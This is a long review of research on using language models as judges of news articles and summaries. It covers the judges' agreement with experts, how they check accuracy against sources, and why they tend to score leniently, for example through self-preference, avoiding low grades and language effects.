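High agreement can also hide failures on the texts that matter most to an editor, the ones that should not run. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, looked for these failures in the same news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used. They counted a summary as poor on a dimension if the summarisation experts had rated it 3 or lower out of 5, and checked whether models did the same.

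The table gives the results for GPT-4, one of the best judges in the study. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, compare GPT-4's overall agreement with the experts to that of a hypothetical judge that passes every summary.

| Dimension | Poor, according to the experts | Share of these GPT-4 found | Share of GPT-4's "poor" verdicts the experts shared | GPT-4's agreement | Agreement if everything passes |
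|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 48% | 79% | 73% | 59% |
| Consistency | 10% | 71% | 65% | 94% | 90% |
| Fluency | 7% | 43% | 52% | 93% | 93% |
| Relevance | 21% | 69% | 44% | 75% | 79% |

On fluency, a judge that never found fault with anything would do as well as GPT-4, and on relevance it would do better.

GPT-4 was also more lenient than the experts on coherence and more severe on relevance. It rated about 25% of the summaries incoherent, compared with the experts' 41%, and about 33% poor on relevance, compared with their 21%. A developer who used GPT-4 to collect incoherent summaries would find fewer than half of them.

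Li, Wu and colleagues read the models' written reasons and found that models often judged something other than the dimension named in the prompt. When a summary contradicted its source, models also lowered its marks for coherence and fluency, but the experts did not. GPT-4 gave summaries of one or two sentences lower marks for relevance because they omitted details, although relevance in the rubric depends only on whether the included information is important. It also had trouble with summaries copied straight from the start of the article. Models did catch some spelling errors that the experts had missed.

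Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that judging overall quality is likely to work better than judging fixed dimensions. This is compatible with NewsAgent's results, which appear to show the opposite, because NewsAgent's judge used the dimensions as steps towards an overall verdict, and only that verdict had to match people's. A judge can assign a fault to the wrong dimension and still choose the article people prefer.

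Combining judges helped a little when they were all good. For coherence, averaging the scores of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B gave an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the best of the three alone. Three weaker models together reached only 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the best of them alone. Crowdworkers were worse than GPT-4 at this task and found only 22% of the incoherent summaries.

### Deliberately flawed summaries in Italian

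In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni had GPT-4o write fifty summaries of ten Italian news articles that were too recent for the models to have seen in training. They deliberately varied the quality of the summaries. To make an incoherent one, for instance, GPT-4o shuffled the parts of the story but kept the facts correct. People checked the summaries, and one expert then scored each on coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance and ordering, following guidelines based on professional editors' practice.

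The 24 judges' scores differed from the expert's by an average of 1.04 to 1.84 points on the five-point scale. Most judges scored higher than the expert, especially on fluency and coherence, where they often gave a 4 or 5 to summaries that the expert scored in the middle of the scale. The examples in the prompt covered good and bad summaries equally, so the models were not just copying high scores from the examples.

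The ranking was also poor. The paper's abstract reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 with the expert on dimensions such as relevance, but the highest correlation in its results table is 0.277, for OpenAI's o4-mini. That figure seems to combine all the dimensions, and a combined figure can be lower than those for individual dimensions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The models agreed with each other much more than with the expert. GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with GPT-4o's and 0.73 with Qwen 3 14B's, but only 0.10 with the expert's. Because there was only one expert, some of that gap may reflect one person's habits. Still, a developer could easily mistake the close agreement between two of these models for confirmation that both were right.

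### Proprietary and open judges

Barnes and colleagues also tested seven judges on their Basque and Spanish summaries. Each judge scored one dimension at a time, with a human-written summary as an example of a 5. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking, first for Basque, then for Spanish. Completeness means covering who, what, when, where, why and how. The last column uses only the length of the summaries.

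| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | Prometheus 2 7B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.17 / 0.03 | −0.41 / −0.58 |
| Consistency | 0.57 / 0.11 | 0.06 / −0.05 | 0.42 / −0.01 | −0.32 / −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.76 / −0.06 | 0.18 / −0.10 | 0.09 / −0.17 | −0.23 / 0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.51 / 0.22 | −0.38 / −0.11 | −0.05 / −0.25 | −0.89 / −0.62 |
| Completeness | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.66 |

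GPT-4o, a proprietary model, ranked the systems on coherence and completeness much as people did. The open judges did so only on completeness, and the larger versions of Qwen and Prometheus were no better overall than the smaller ones. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the open judges had been trained to evaluate only English, while the proprietary models may have had broader training. All the judges were bad at ranking the systems on Spanish fluency, but the models' summaries averaged 4.82 out of 5, so there was little difference to detect. Open models have improved since then, and the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 judges that Haldar and colleagues tested in English came close to the experts on coherence.

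The fact-checking study also used Prometheus 2 7B as its judge. In Li, Wu and colleagues' English test, Prometheus 2 was about as good as crowdworkers at identifying poor summaries. Some of the disagreement with the fact-checkers may therefore have arisen because the judge was weak.

Even GPT-4o did worst on relevance in Basque, and the length of a summary predicted the human ranking for relevance better than any of the seven model judges did. People gave longer summaries lower marks for relevance because the guidelines told them to penalise redundant and excess information. The models had to apply the same criterion, but some of the open ones tended to rank the systems in the reverse order. They were much better at judging completeness, so they could tell when a summary contained the important facts, but not when it contained too much else.

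Professionals object to this kind of excess, as the fact-checkers did in Storm's articles, which the judge still scored highly for relevance. GPT-4 tended to mark short summaries down for omissions, and Qwen's longer articles did well in NewsAgent, which also suggests that model judges favor length. Llama 3 70B, however, tended to mark longer summaries down in Li, Wu and colleagues' test. Still, an editor should not assume that a model judge will prefer a tight news report to a padded one on the same event.

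## Can a model judge accuracy from the text alone?

A model can judge accuracy from the text alone only to a small extent, because the text and the model's training rarely provide enough information to tell whether a news report's claims are true. Studies with good results usually give the model a source or a correct answer to compare against, and they often measure something narrower than accuracy.

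### Three meanings of accuracy

Researchers use the word for three different tasks:

- source agreement: whether the article matches the documents supplied to the judge
- truth: whether events happened as the article reports them
- fair use: whether correct facts and figures leave the reader with a correct impression.

Suppose a model writes a short article from a council's press release and meeting minutes. It reports that the council voted on 12 May to close Riverside library, quotes the council leader as saying "We have run out of options", and adds that visits have fallen by 40% since 2022. In fact, the vote took place on 14 May, and the finance chair made the remark. The 40% figure is correct, but the council halved the library's opening hours in 2023, so visits per opening hour have risen.

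| Fault | Article only | With the press release and minutes | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Only if the article contradicts itself | Yes, from the minutes | Yes, if the minutes or a reliable report are online |
| Misattributed quotation | No | Yes, if the minutes name the speaker | Perhaps, if another outlet quoted the remark correctly |
| Misleading figure | No | No, if the press release gives the same figure without the context | Only if the judge thinks to look up the opening hours |

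If the press release had given the wrong date and there were no minutes, the article would match its source and still be false. A reporter would check the date against the minutes and the quotation against a recording. To check the figure, the reporter would have to ask the library's staff why visits had fallen. A model judge can copy the first two checks by comparing texts, but nothing in the documents would prompt the third.

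ScoreRAG's accuracy grade combines all these tasks in one number. The fact-checkers complained that QRAFT presented something as plain fact when it was true only in a particular context. That complaint was about fair use, which studies of LLM judges rarely test.

Access to search doesn't guarantee a good verdict on truth either, as Wilde and colleagues found with their judge for factual claims.

### Judging without a reference

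A judge with nothing to check an answer against has to know the correct answer already. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives a simple model of this for questions with one right answer, in which the judge works out its own answer and compares. Suppose a judge answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly and picks evenly among the three wrong options on the rest. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept 60% of the correct answers and about 13% of the wrong ones (0.4 / 3). Most of its mistakes will be rejections of correct answers.

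Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what judge models knew about a task, then had them mark answers with and without a reference answer, in three languages. Without one, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human verdicts on the subset that people had also marked.

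The 85% is the largest effect in the study, not a typical one, but the judges erred by being too lenient, whereas a judge that accepted only what it could confirm would be strict about unfamiliar claims. These judges probably accepted answers that sounded right without confirming them, or shared some of the false beliefs behind them.

A judge loses less without a reference answer when it can work out the answer itself. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' work on structured mathematical problems well even without a solution to consult, and Gemini's marks correlated at 0.845 with the human ranking. The result was very different for harder science in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which covers 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, only about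 a fifth of them correct. Removing the answer key hurt the judging far more than changing the judge model did, and neither of the two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without it. *No Free Labels* (2025) also found that judges without a correct reference agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

News is more like the solar cells than the physics problems, because a model cannot work out what day a council voted by reasoning alone.

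### What a source adds

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge gains from seeing the material a text was based on. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. The judge read this reply three times without the passages and found no fault, since a careful assistant should admit when it doesn't know. Once it had the passages, the judge found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

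Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of statements labelled by whether a source document supports them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported statements that a judge flags and the share of supported ones that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but every judge scored far higher with the source than any did without it.

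An editor using a judge with a score of about 0.78 would still have a lot to do. Suppose an article contains forty factual statements, two of them wrong, and the judge catches 78% of errors but also flags 22% of correct statements. It will flag about ten statements, of which only one or two will be real errors.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the tests. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their preset thresholds, so the theory behind the study did poorly. Having the source helped every judge, so that finding doesn't depend on the theory.

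Their results also suggest that a newsroom needn't give the judge all its source material. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, and placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the right source with a plausible but incorrect document of the same length did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A search for sources on the library story could easily return a report on a different library.

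### When the reference itself is the problem

A correct reference may be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference left out something true. In news, this could penalise original reporting, because a judge that checks an article against earlier coverage will find no support for a new fact the reporter obtained in an interview.

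A false reference can also make a judge's marks less accurate. In one condition, the physics study gave the judges a deliberately wrong model solution. On one subset of questions, this raised their average error from 0.04–0.12 of the available marks to 0.29–0.60. Some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. On the structured problems, the judges still ranked the students fairly well, and Gemini's correlation with the human ranking fell only to 0.744, so comparing rankings alone would have missed much of the error.

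For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary could make its judgments worse. A judge given only the reference summary did no better than one given nothing to check against (balanced accuracy of 0.552, compared with 0.565). Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. This is probably because an article can have many correct summaries, and a judge that treats one as the standard may object to any true detail missing from it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

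### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. They built a writing test from professional texts such as essays, reports, fiction and contracts. Models had to fill a gap in a text, expand an outline, revise a draft, or write a whole piece from a short brief. GPT-5.2 scored the results using a rubric, a set of traits and a reference, normally the professional's own text.

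To check the judge, the researchers recruited 36 people with expertise in writing, who rated model-written texts from 1 to 5. They then paired the texts and counted how often the judge's scores favoured the same one as the experts' scores, first with the full set-up and then with one part removed:

| Set-up | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from a brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
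| Full | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Agreement fell by an average of 25.5 percentage points without the reference, compared with 14.5 without the rubric and 11 without the traits. For pieces written from a brief, the task most like writing a news article, the judge did little better than guessing. The sample covered fifty briefs or drafts per task, and each percentage appears to be based on about fifty pairs. If so, the difference between 72% and 76% in the first column is two pairs, while the drop from 92% to 56% is eighteen.

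The reference in this test is evidence of good writing but not of accuracy, because nobody checked facts against outside sources. Feng and colleagues derived each brief from a professional text, so the reference shows the judge how a skilled writer handled that assignment. In about a tenth of cases, they replaced the professional text with a model's text that had beaten it in a blind comparison. A news agency's report on the same event could help a judge in much the same way, by showing how much detail and background the story needs. For accuracy, Kumar and colleagues' result suggests giving the judge the original documents instead.

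### The 5W1H study

The highest figures for agreement between model judges and journalists come from a study in which the judges always had the source. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge Models for 5W1H Extraction Evaluation* (Cassola-Bacallao, Morales-Donaire and colleagues, 2026) used 319 short extracts from Spanish news articles that answer who, what, when, where, why and how (5W1H). Five language models wrote 225 of them. The other 94 consisted of passages that people had marked in the articles, and covered only who, what, when and where.

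GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received the extract and the full article. They scored the extract from 1 to 5 on six criteria and explained each score:

- factual accuracy
- completeness
- relevance and conciseness
- clarity and readability
- faithfulness to the source
- overall coherence.

Two journalists then read the article, the extract, and the judge's score and explanation, and rated how far they agreed with the score. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as accepting it. The journalists accepted 98.07% of GPT-4.1's scores, 98.64% of Gemini's and 99.79% of Claude's.

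These percentages don't show that the journalists would have given the same scores. They saw the judge's score and a fluent argument for it before forming their own opinion, and agreeing with a score is easier than coming up with one. Both journalists were also co-authors of the study, as the paper acknowledges. The study's kappa of 0.67 measures how consistently the two journalists approved or disapproved of the judges' scores on a sample of 100 extracts, not agreement between a judge and a journalist.

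The journalists approved nearly all the scores from all three judges, even though the judges' scores for the same extracts had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.68. This shows that the acceptance test was permissive. A journalist may find both a 4 and a 5 reasonable for the same extract, so acceptance rules out bad scores without identifying the right one. A stricter test would have the journalists score each extract before seeing the judge's score.

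Despite its name, the factual accuracy criterion measures agreement with the source. The rubric defines it as whether the information is correct and verifiable against the source text, so it is very similar to faithfulness. If a newspaper had printed the wrong date for the council vote, an extract that repeated it would deserve a 5 on both. The journalists rejected only 0.52% of the factual accuracy scores, which supports using strong models to check a short text against an article. They rejected 3.87% of the completeness scores, which fits the difficulty models have with omissions. GPT-4.1 did worst on completeness, with about 28 of its 319 scores rejected. Cassola-Bacallao and colleagues also saw errors in articles with several dates, where the date of an event and the date of the report are easy to confuse.

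### Accuracy left out of the criteria

A study can also avoid the hard part of judging accuracy by choosing criteria that don't require it. Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, collected ten articles from each of 34 Italian news sites and asked GPT-4o six questions about each one. They adapted five of the questions from the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk. These ask whether the headline matches the story, whether the article opens with a summary of the main facts, whether it targets a person or group negatively, how biased it is and how sensational its language is. They added the sixth, about the type of article.

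Two of the three annotators were experts from a university media and communication unit, and the third was a PhD student in data science. Two annotators assessed each article and could consult each other when in doubt. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers only with those that both annotators had agreed on, which removes the most debatable cases and probably raises the figures.

GPT-4o and the annotators agreed most on negative targeting (kappa 0.71). They agreed much less on bias (0.21) and sensational language (0.17), because GPT-4o found more of both. For example, the annotators rated 188 articles completely neutral in tone, while GPT-4o rated only 84 neutral. When the researchers reduced the four possible answers to two, kappa rose to 0.48 for bias and 0.55 for sensational language. They made this change after examining GPT-4o's errors on the same articles, so the gain might be smaller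 on new ones.

None of the six questions is about whether the article is true. The closest is headline accuracy, which only requires comparing the headline with the article. Even so, it was not among the three criteria that reached a kappa of 0.4 with the original questions. That could be because few headlines were inaccurate, since kappa tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same answer. When people later reviewed eleven cases where the annotators seriously disagreed about a headline, they found GPT-4o's answer correct in nine.

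The Index's full list includes a check of whether another reliable outlet covered the same event. Pratelli and colleagues left it out because it requires more than one source. Their results therefore support using a model to screen articles for tone and targeting, but do not show whether a model can detect a false report written in a sober style.

### Word associations or checking?

Models agree fairly well with experts about which news outlets are reliable, even though the models have not investigated the outlets. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked them to label each site reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared the labels with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

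NewsGuard's trained journalists and editors score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and a site needs 60 to count as reliable, according to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. The criteria include whether the site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion, avoids deceptive headlines and discloses who owns it. To judge several of these, the raters have to look beyond the homepage and follow the site's record over time.

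The models labelled between 85% and 97% of NewsGuard's unreliable sites as unreliable. They made more mistakes on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled 32% of them as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show what earned a site its good rating, such as a corrections policy. The models also mislabelled reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left.

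Another test gave the models only the outlet's web address, without its homepage. Gemini's F1 was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT's was 0.77 and 0.79. Reading the homepage made almost no difference to GPT, so it must have relied mostly on what it had learned about the outlet in training.

Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords to explain each rating. For reliable sites, the models gave terms related to neutrality and transparency, and two of them often gave "local news". For unreliable sites, they gave words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that summarised the content were similar for both groups, so the ratings seem to depend more on framing than on subject. The researchers conclude that models may match experts through word associations and statistical patterns, without doing the checking that makes the experts' ratings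 meaningful. They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

The test with web addresses is stronger evidence for this than the keywords. A model writes its keywords as part of its answer, so they may not describe how it arrived at the rating. Loru and colleagues themselves treat the keywords as indirect evidence.

The ratings can be useful even if the argument about method is right. Editors also know a national newspaper's reputation without checking it every day. Someone sorting thousands of sites needs accurate labels and may not care how a model arrived at them. The models often agreed more than 90% of the time with another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, on sites it puts at the top or bottom of its credibility scale. An essay in *Scientific American* argues that models cannot check their output against the world, but it also calls them extraordinarily powerful tools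 when people use them for what they are.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' ratings of 47 outlets in the United States and Germany with expert ratings and public opinion. As in earlier research, the models' ratings were consistently close to the experts'. They were less close to the public's, and on American outlets they were closest to the views of people on the centre-left.

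A model's associations with an outlet seldom conflict with the facts when the outlet is well known and has a stable reputation. They conflict more often for reliable right-leaning sites and for sites of medium credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable. An outlet's reputation is also little help in judging whether one of its articles has the right date.

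AI-generated news is the hardest case for a model judging accuracy from the text alone. A sensational tone may be a useful warning sign on a conspiracy site, but a language model can write a false account of a council vote in the same neutral, professional style as a true one, so the wording doesn't show which is false. The generated account also has no publishing record for the judge to remember.

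## Why are model judges often lenient, and when are they harsher?

In the two studies that compared a model's scores for generated articles with those of news professionals, the model scored higher by an average of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Researchers have proposed several causes, but they tested most of them on exam answers, search results, program code and job performance, so applying them to news is usually an inference. In some of those fields, model judges give lower scores than people do, so a good explanation has to account for both leniency and harshness. A model can also look lenient either because it scores high or because the people it is compared with score low.

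### Looking for faults without a professional's standard

A judge that starts from full marks and deducts for each fault it finds will give a 5 to any article in which it finds none. Lin and Tsai give roughly this explanation for their judge's high scores. A professional also looks for faults, but knows what a good article contains, and so takes marks off for a thin argument even if every sentence is correct.

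Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public procurement. The models did satisfactorily on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, a legal analysis of a case. When a model marked the written answers, its assessments often diverged from those of the official committee. Karp and colleagues list wrong citations of legal provisions and poor argument among the weaknesses they found. Poor argument is hard to spot by scanning for errors, because each sentence may be acceptable by itself. However, one case in one exam is not enough to measure a consistent difference between model and human marks, and a legal committee applies a more formal standard than most newsrooms.

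*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test by changing the judge's starting assumption. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles from 1 to 5. An ordinary prompt asked for consistent scoring against a rubric. A strict prompt used the same rubric but told the judge to assume that the text had flaws. For essays, it also capped the score at 3 wherever the judge found no specific evidence of quality.

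| | Human raters | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean essays | 3.49 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| News summaries | 4.29 | 3.94 | 3.67 |

With the same texts and models, the strict prompt lowered the average score by about 0.6 points for essays and 0.3 for summaries. Much of a judge's leniency or severity can therefore come from how it scores when it has found no evidence either way. ScoreRAG's rubric sets a generous default for accuracy, because an article with no hallucinations or wrong assumptions earns a 5, so a judge that finds none because it hasn't checked would give a 5.

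With the strict prompt, the judges' scores moved further from the human scores, and their ranking of the texts became very slightly worse (the average Spearman correlation fell from 0.504 to 0.499 for essays and from 0.458 to 0.447 for summaries). Changing the default therefore shifts the scores without helping the judge notice what a professional would. Of all the causes, this one probably carries over to news most easily, because it depends more on the prompt than on the kind of text, and half of the test used news summaries.

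### Approving good and bad work alike

A judge may also approve nearly everything, which shows up in two rates. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge approves, and the true negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 100% on both. A judge that approves everything also has a true positive rate of 100%, but its true negative rate is 0%.

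Researchers at the National University of Singapore tested how well 14 models judge feedback on code. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged the feedback from all 14. Overall, according to AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also approved the least valid feedback, 83.8%.

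These rates can explain compression as well as leniency. Suppose one system writes 90 sound articles out of 100 and another writes 60. A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% would approve, on average, 86.4 of the better system's sound articles and 7.5 of its ten bad ones. The table gives both systems' totals for this judge and for one with Gemini's rates.

| | Better system | Weaker system | Gap |
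|---|---|---|---|
| Sound articles | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Approved by a typical judge | 93.9 | 87.6 | 6.3 |
| Approved by a judge with Gemini's rates | 80.1 | 68.9 | 11.2 |

The typical judge is slightly lenient towards the better system and very lenient towards the weaker one, as in ScoreRAG and the fact-checking study. The judge with Gemini's rates is harsh towards the better system and lenient towards the weaker one. Whether the same judge approves too many texts or too few therefore depends partly on what share of them is sound. The typical judge approves too many when fewer than about 95% are sound, and the judge with Gemini's rates does so when fewer than about 74% are.

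It is uncertain how well the rates themselves apply to news, because an article can be partly good, while feedback on a program is either valid or invalid and the program's fault can be found in its code. Judges can do much better when they have something to compare a text with. Fox and colleagues gave their judges a transcript to check clinical notes against, and the judges usually marked down notes with added or altered facts, though they often missed omissions.

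*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked several models whether news claims were true or false. The 320 claims included false statements about well-known facts, genuine updates to such facts, and true and false statements about invented people. On one set of claims, no judge accepted more than 1% without a supporting news report. With reports, acceptance rose sharply for both lies and true updates. Gemini Pro accepted 76% when it received three identical copies of a report and 100% when the three reports had different wording, whereas Llama 3.2 accepted fewer with different wording (34%) than with identical copies (71%).

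A model that approves most finished work can still reject an unsupported claim, perhaps because it is being asked a different question. A judge asked whether a standalone claim is true can rely only on its own knowledge, which recent events will contradict or go beyond. When it scores an article, the claim appears among quotations, dates and attributed statements, which resemble supporting reports. No study here compares the two tasks using the same claims, but the difference between them makes it risky to infer a judge's leniency on articles from how it handles single claims.

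### Preferring probable text, or its own

A language model assigns a probability to every text, and a text with a high probability has low perplexity. Generated articles consist largely of wording to which a model assigned a high probability. If model judges reward low perplexity, they will favour generated articles, and perhaps favour those from their own model most.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) gave this idea early support. It compared human ratings on 34 criteria with scores from seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. It also tested perplexity as a quality score, which doesn't involve asking the model for a judgment. For criteria about how well a text reads, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for simple prompting. On the news summaries that Song and colleagues later used, the average correlation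 was 0.41 for perplexity and 0.38 for a prompt with a full rubric, though only the second average includes GPT-4 Turbo. Detailed rubrics raised the correlation by at most 4%.

The models in that study are now old, and the result shows that perplexity predicts what people like, but not that judges rely on it. Even if they do, this would affect which text gets the higher score, and would not by itself explain why a judge averages 4.6 when a journalist averages 3.8.

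Newer studies suggest that perplexity only partly explains why judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this bias when judges grade with a rubric. It measured the bias as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the judge favours itself. The bias should disappear among texts of equal perplexity if perplexity fully explained it. Among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a programming test, though only 1.03 on a medical one. The bias was stronger when the judge could tell that an answer was its own, reaching 1.88 on the programming test. It also grew with answer length on both tests, perhaps because long answers are harder to evaluate.

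Model judges also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) put this advantage at 6.7 percentage points on average. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise results differed from those of a balanced four-judge panel. A developer who writes articles with one model and scores them with another from the same family therefore has reason to expect somewhat inflated scores.

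Self-preference is a weak explanation for the leniency in the news studies. Prometheus-2, the judge in the fact-checking study, scored articles by GPT-4o-mini about half a point higher than the fact-checkers did, but it is a different model, so it cannot have been favouring its own text. Judges may still favour machine-written prose in general, as Fang and colleagues' small judges did with news summaries. Lin and Tsai don't name the judge in ScoreRAG, so readers can't tell whether self-preference played a part there. Self-preference would also raise the scores of two systems built on the same model by a similar amount, so it can't easily explain the extra leniency towards the weaker one.

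### Avoiding the bottom of the scale

Many judges hardly use the lowest grades. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) grade passages from search results that trained assessors had graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and the year of the test data, 45 to 67% of the models' grades were higher than the human grade, and only 5 to 12% were lower. On average, the models graded 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessors.

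Most of the errors were small. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often called it related or highly relevant. The probabilities the models assigned to their grades did not help identify the errors, because they were about as high for wrong grades as for right ones.

Some of this excess would arise even without leniency. A passage that deserves a 0 can only be graded correctly or too high, so random mistakes on irrelevant passages push the average up. Random mistakes on texts that deserve a 5 pull it down. The share of overrated passages therefore depends on how many bad passages the test contains, and a judge would have more room to err downwards on a sample of good journalism.

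Yu and colleagues also had the models compare pairs of passages in both orders. In 24 to 45% of pairs, the models changed their choice when the order changed, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. This happened in nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an irrelevant one. The models consistently preferred the worse passage in only 4 to 10% of pairs, and their consistent choices were right at least 85% of the time. But they often failed to recognize how much worse the bad passages were, which again produces compression.

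The judges also gave passages lower grades when another model had shortened them without changing their meaning. Lengthening a passage raised a low grade but sometimes reduced a high one. A short news item could lose marks in the same way, though these judges were assessing whether a passage answered a search query, a much narrower question than whether an article is good.

A stronger model also rarely gave low ratings when judging people. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate how the chief executives of S&P 500 companies had performed in 2024. On a standard scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to "outstanding", it put about 60% of them at the midpoint, almost never gave a 1 and seldom gave a 2. The researchers then told it to give a 1 only to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. It still gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1 and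 3.4% a 2, instead of 20% each.

Rating five executives at once spread the scores out more, but it still put only 0.8% of them in the bottom fifth and raised the average on both scales. A method that improves how well a model distinguishes between executives can therefore leave its use of low scores unchanged or make it worse, and the reverse is also true.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model is lenient because it learned from texts in which people tend to write positively about leaders and avoid harsh ratings. They didn't test this directly, but it is plausible because human managers show the same pattern in published data. The explanation fits journalism less well. Editors' comments on drafts are often blunt, and few are public, so a model may have learned little about how editors mark.

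In the study's last experiment, which is the most useful for news, GPT-5-mini rated crowdworkers who had completed well-defined tasks, using noisy but objective information about their performance. Its leniency disappeared, and its ratings were close to the best estimates that anyone could calculate from that information. They were also much more accurate than the ratings of humans, who had been generous when a worker's bonus depended on the rating. The model was therefore lenient when it had to supply its own standard, but not when it had numbers to work from. An article doesn't come with a number for quality, but a judge could receive similar information about its accuracy, such as a list of claims with the result of each check.

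### Languages with less training data

Judges also give higher scores in languages that are rarer on the web. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four models on chatbot answers that professional translators had put into 22 languages besides English, with people checking the translations. The content was the same in every language, so the scores should have been too, but the models' average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom.

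Two other judges showed the same pattern on a smaller selection. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and between 0.7 and 1.3 for Qwen3-32B. The judges still mostly picked the better of two answers in each language, so checking pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem. But a publisher who accepted everything above a fixed score would accept more in Hindi than in English.

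Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a model might judge a text more leniently when it is less certain what good writing looks like in that language. For models trained specifically to score answers, the languages that were hardest for the model to predict did receive the highest scores, with a correlation of 0.81. But uncertainty is at best part of the explanation, because language still predicted the score after the researchers accounted for uncertainty, and within a single language, the less predictable chatbot answers tended to score lower.

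In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a multilingual judge that compared two answers directly favoured English over Chinese, and differences in perplexity explained only part of this bias. A judge could score a Chinese article generously when it reads only that article and still pick the English version when it sees both.

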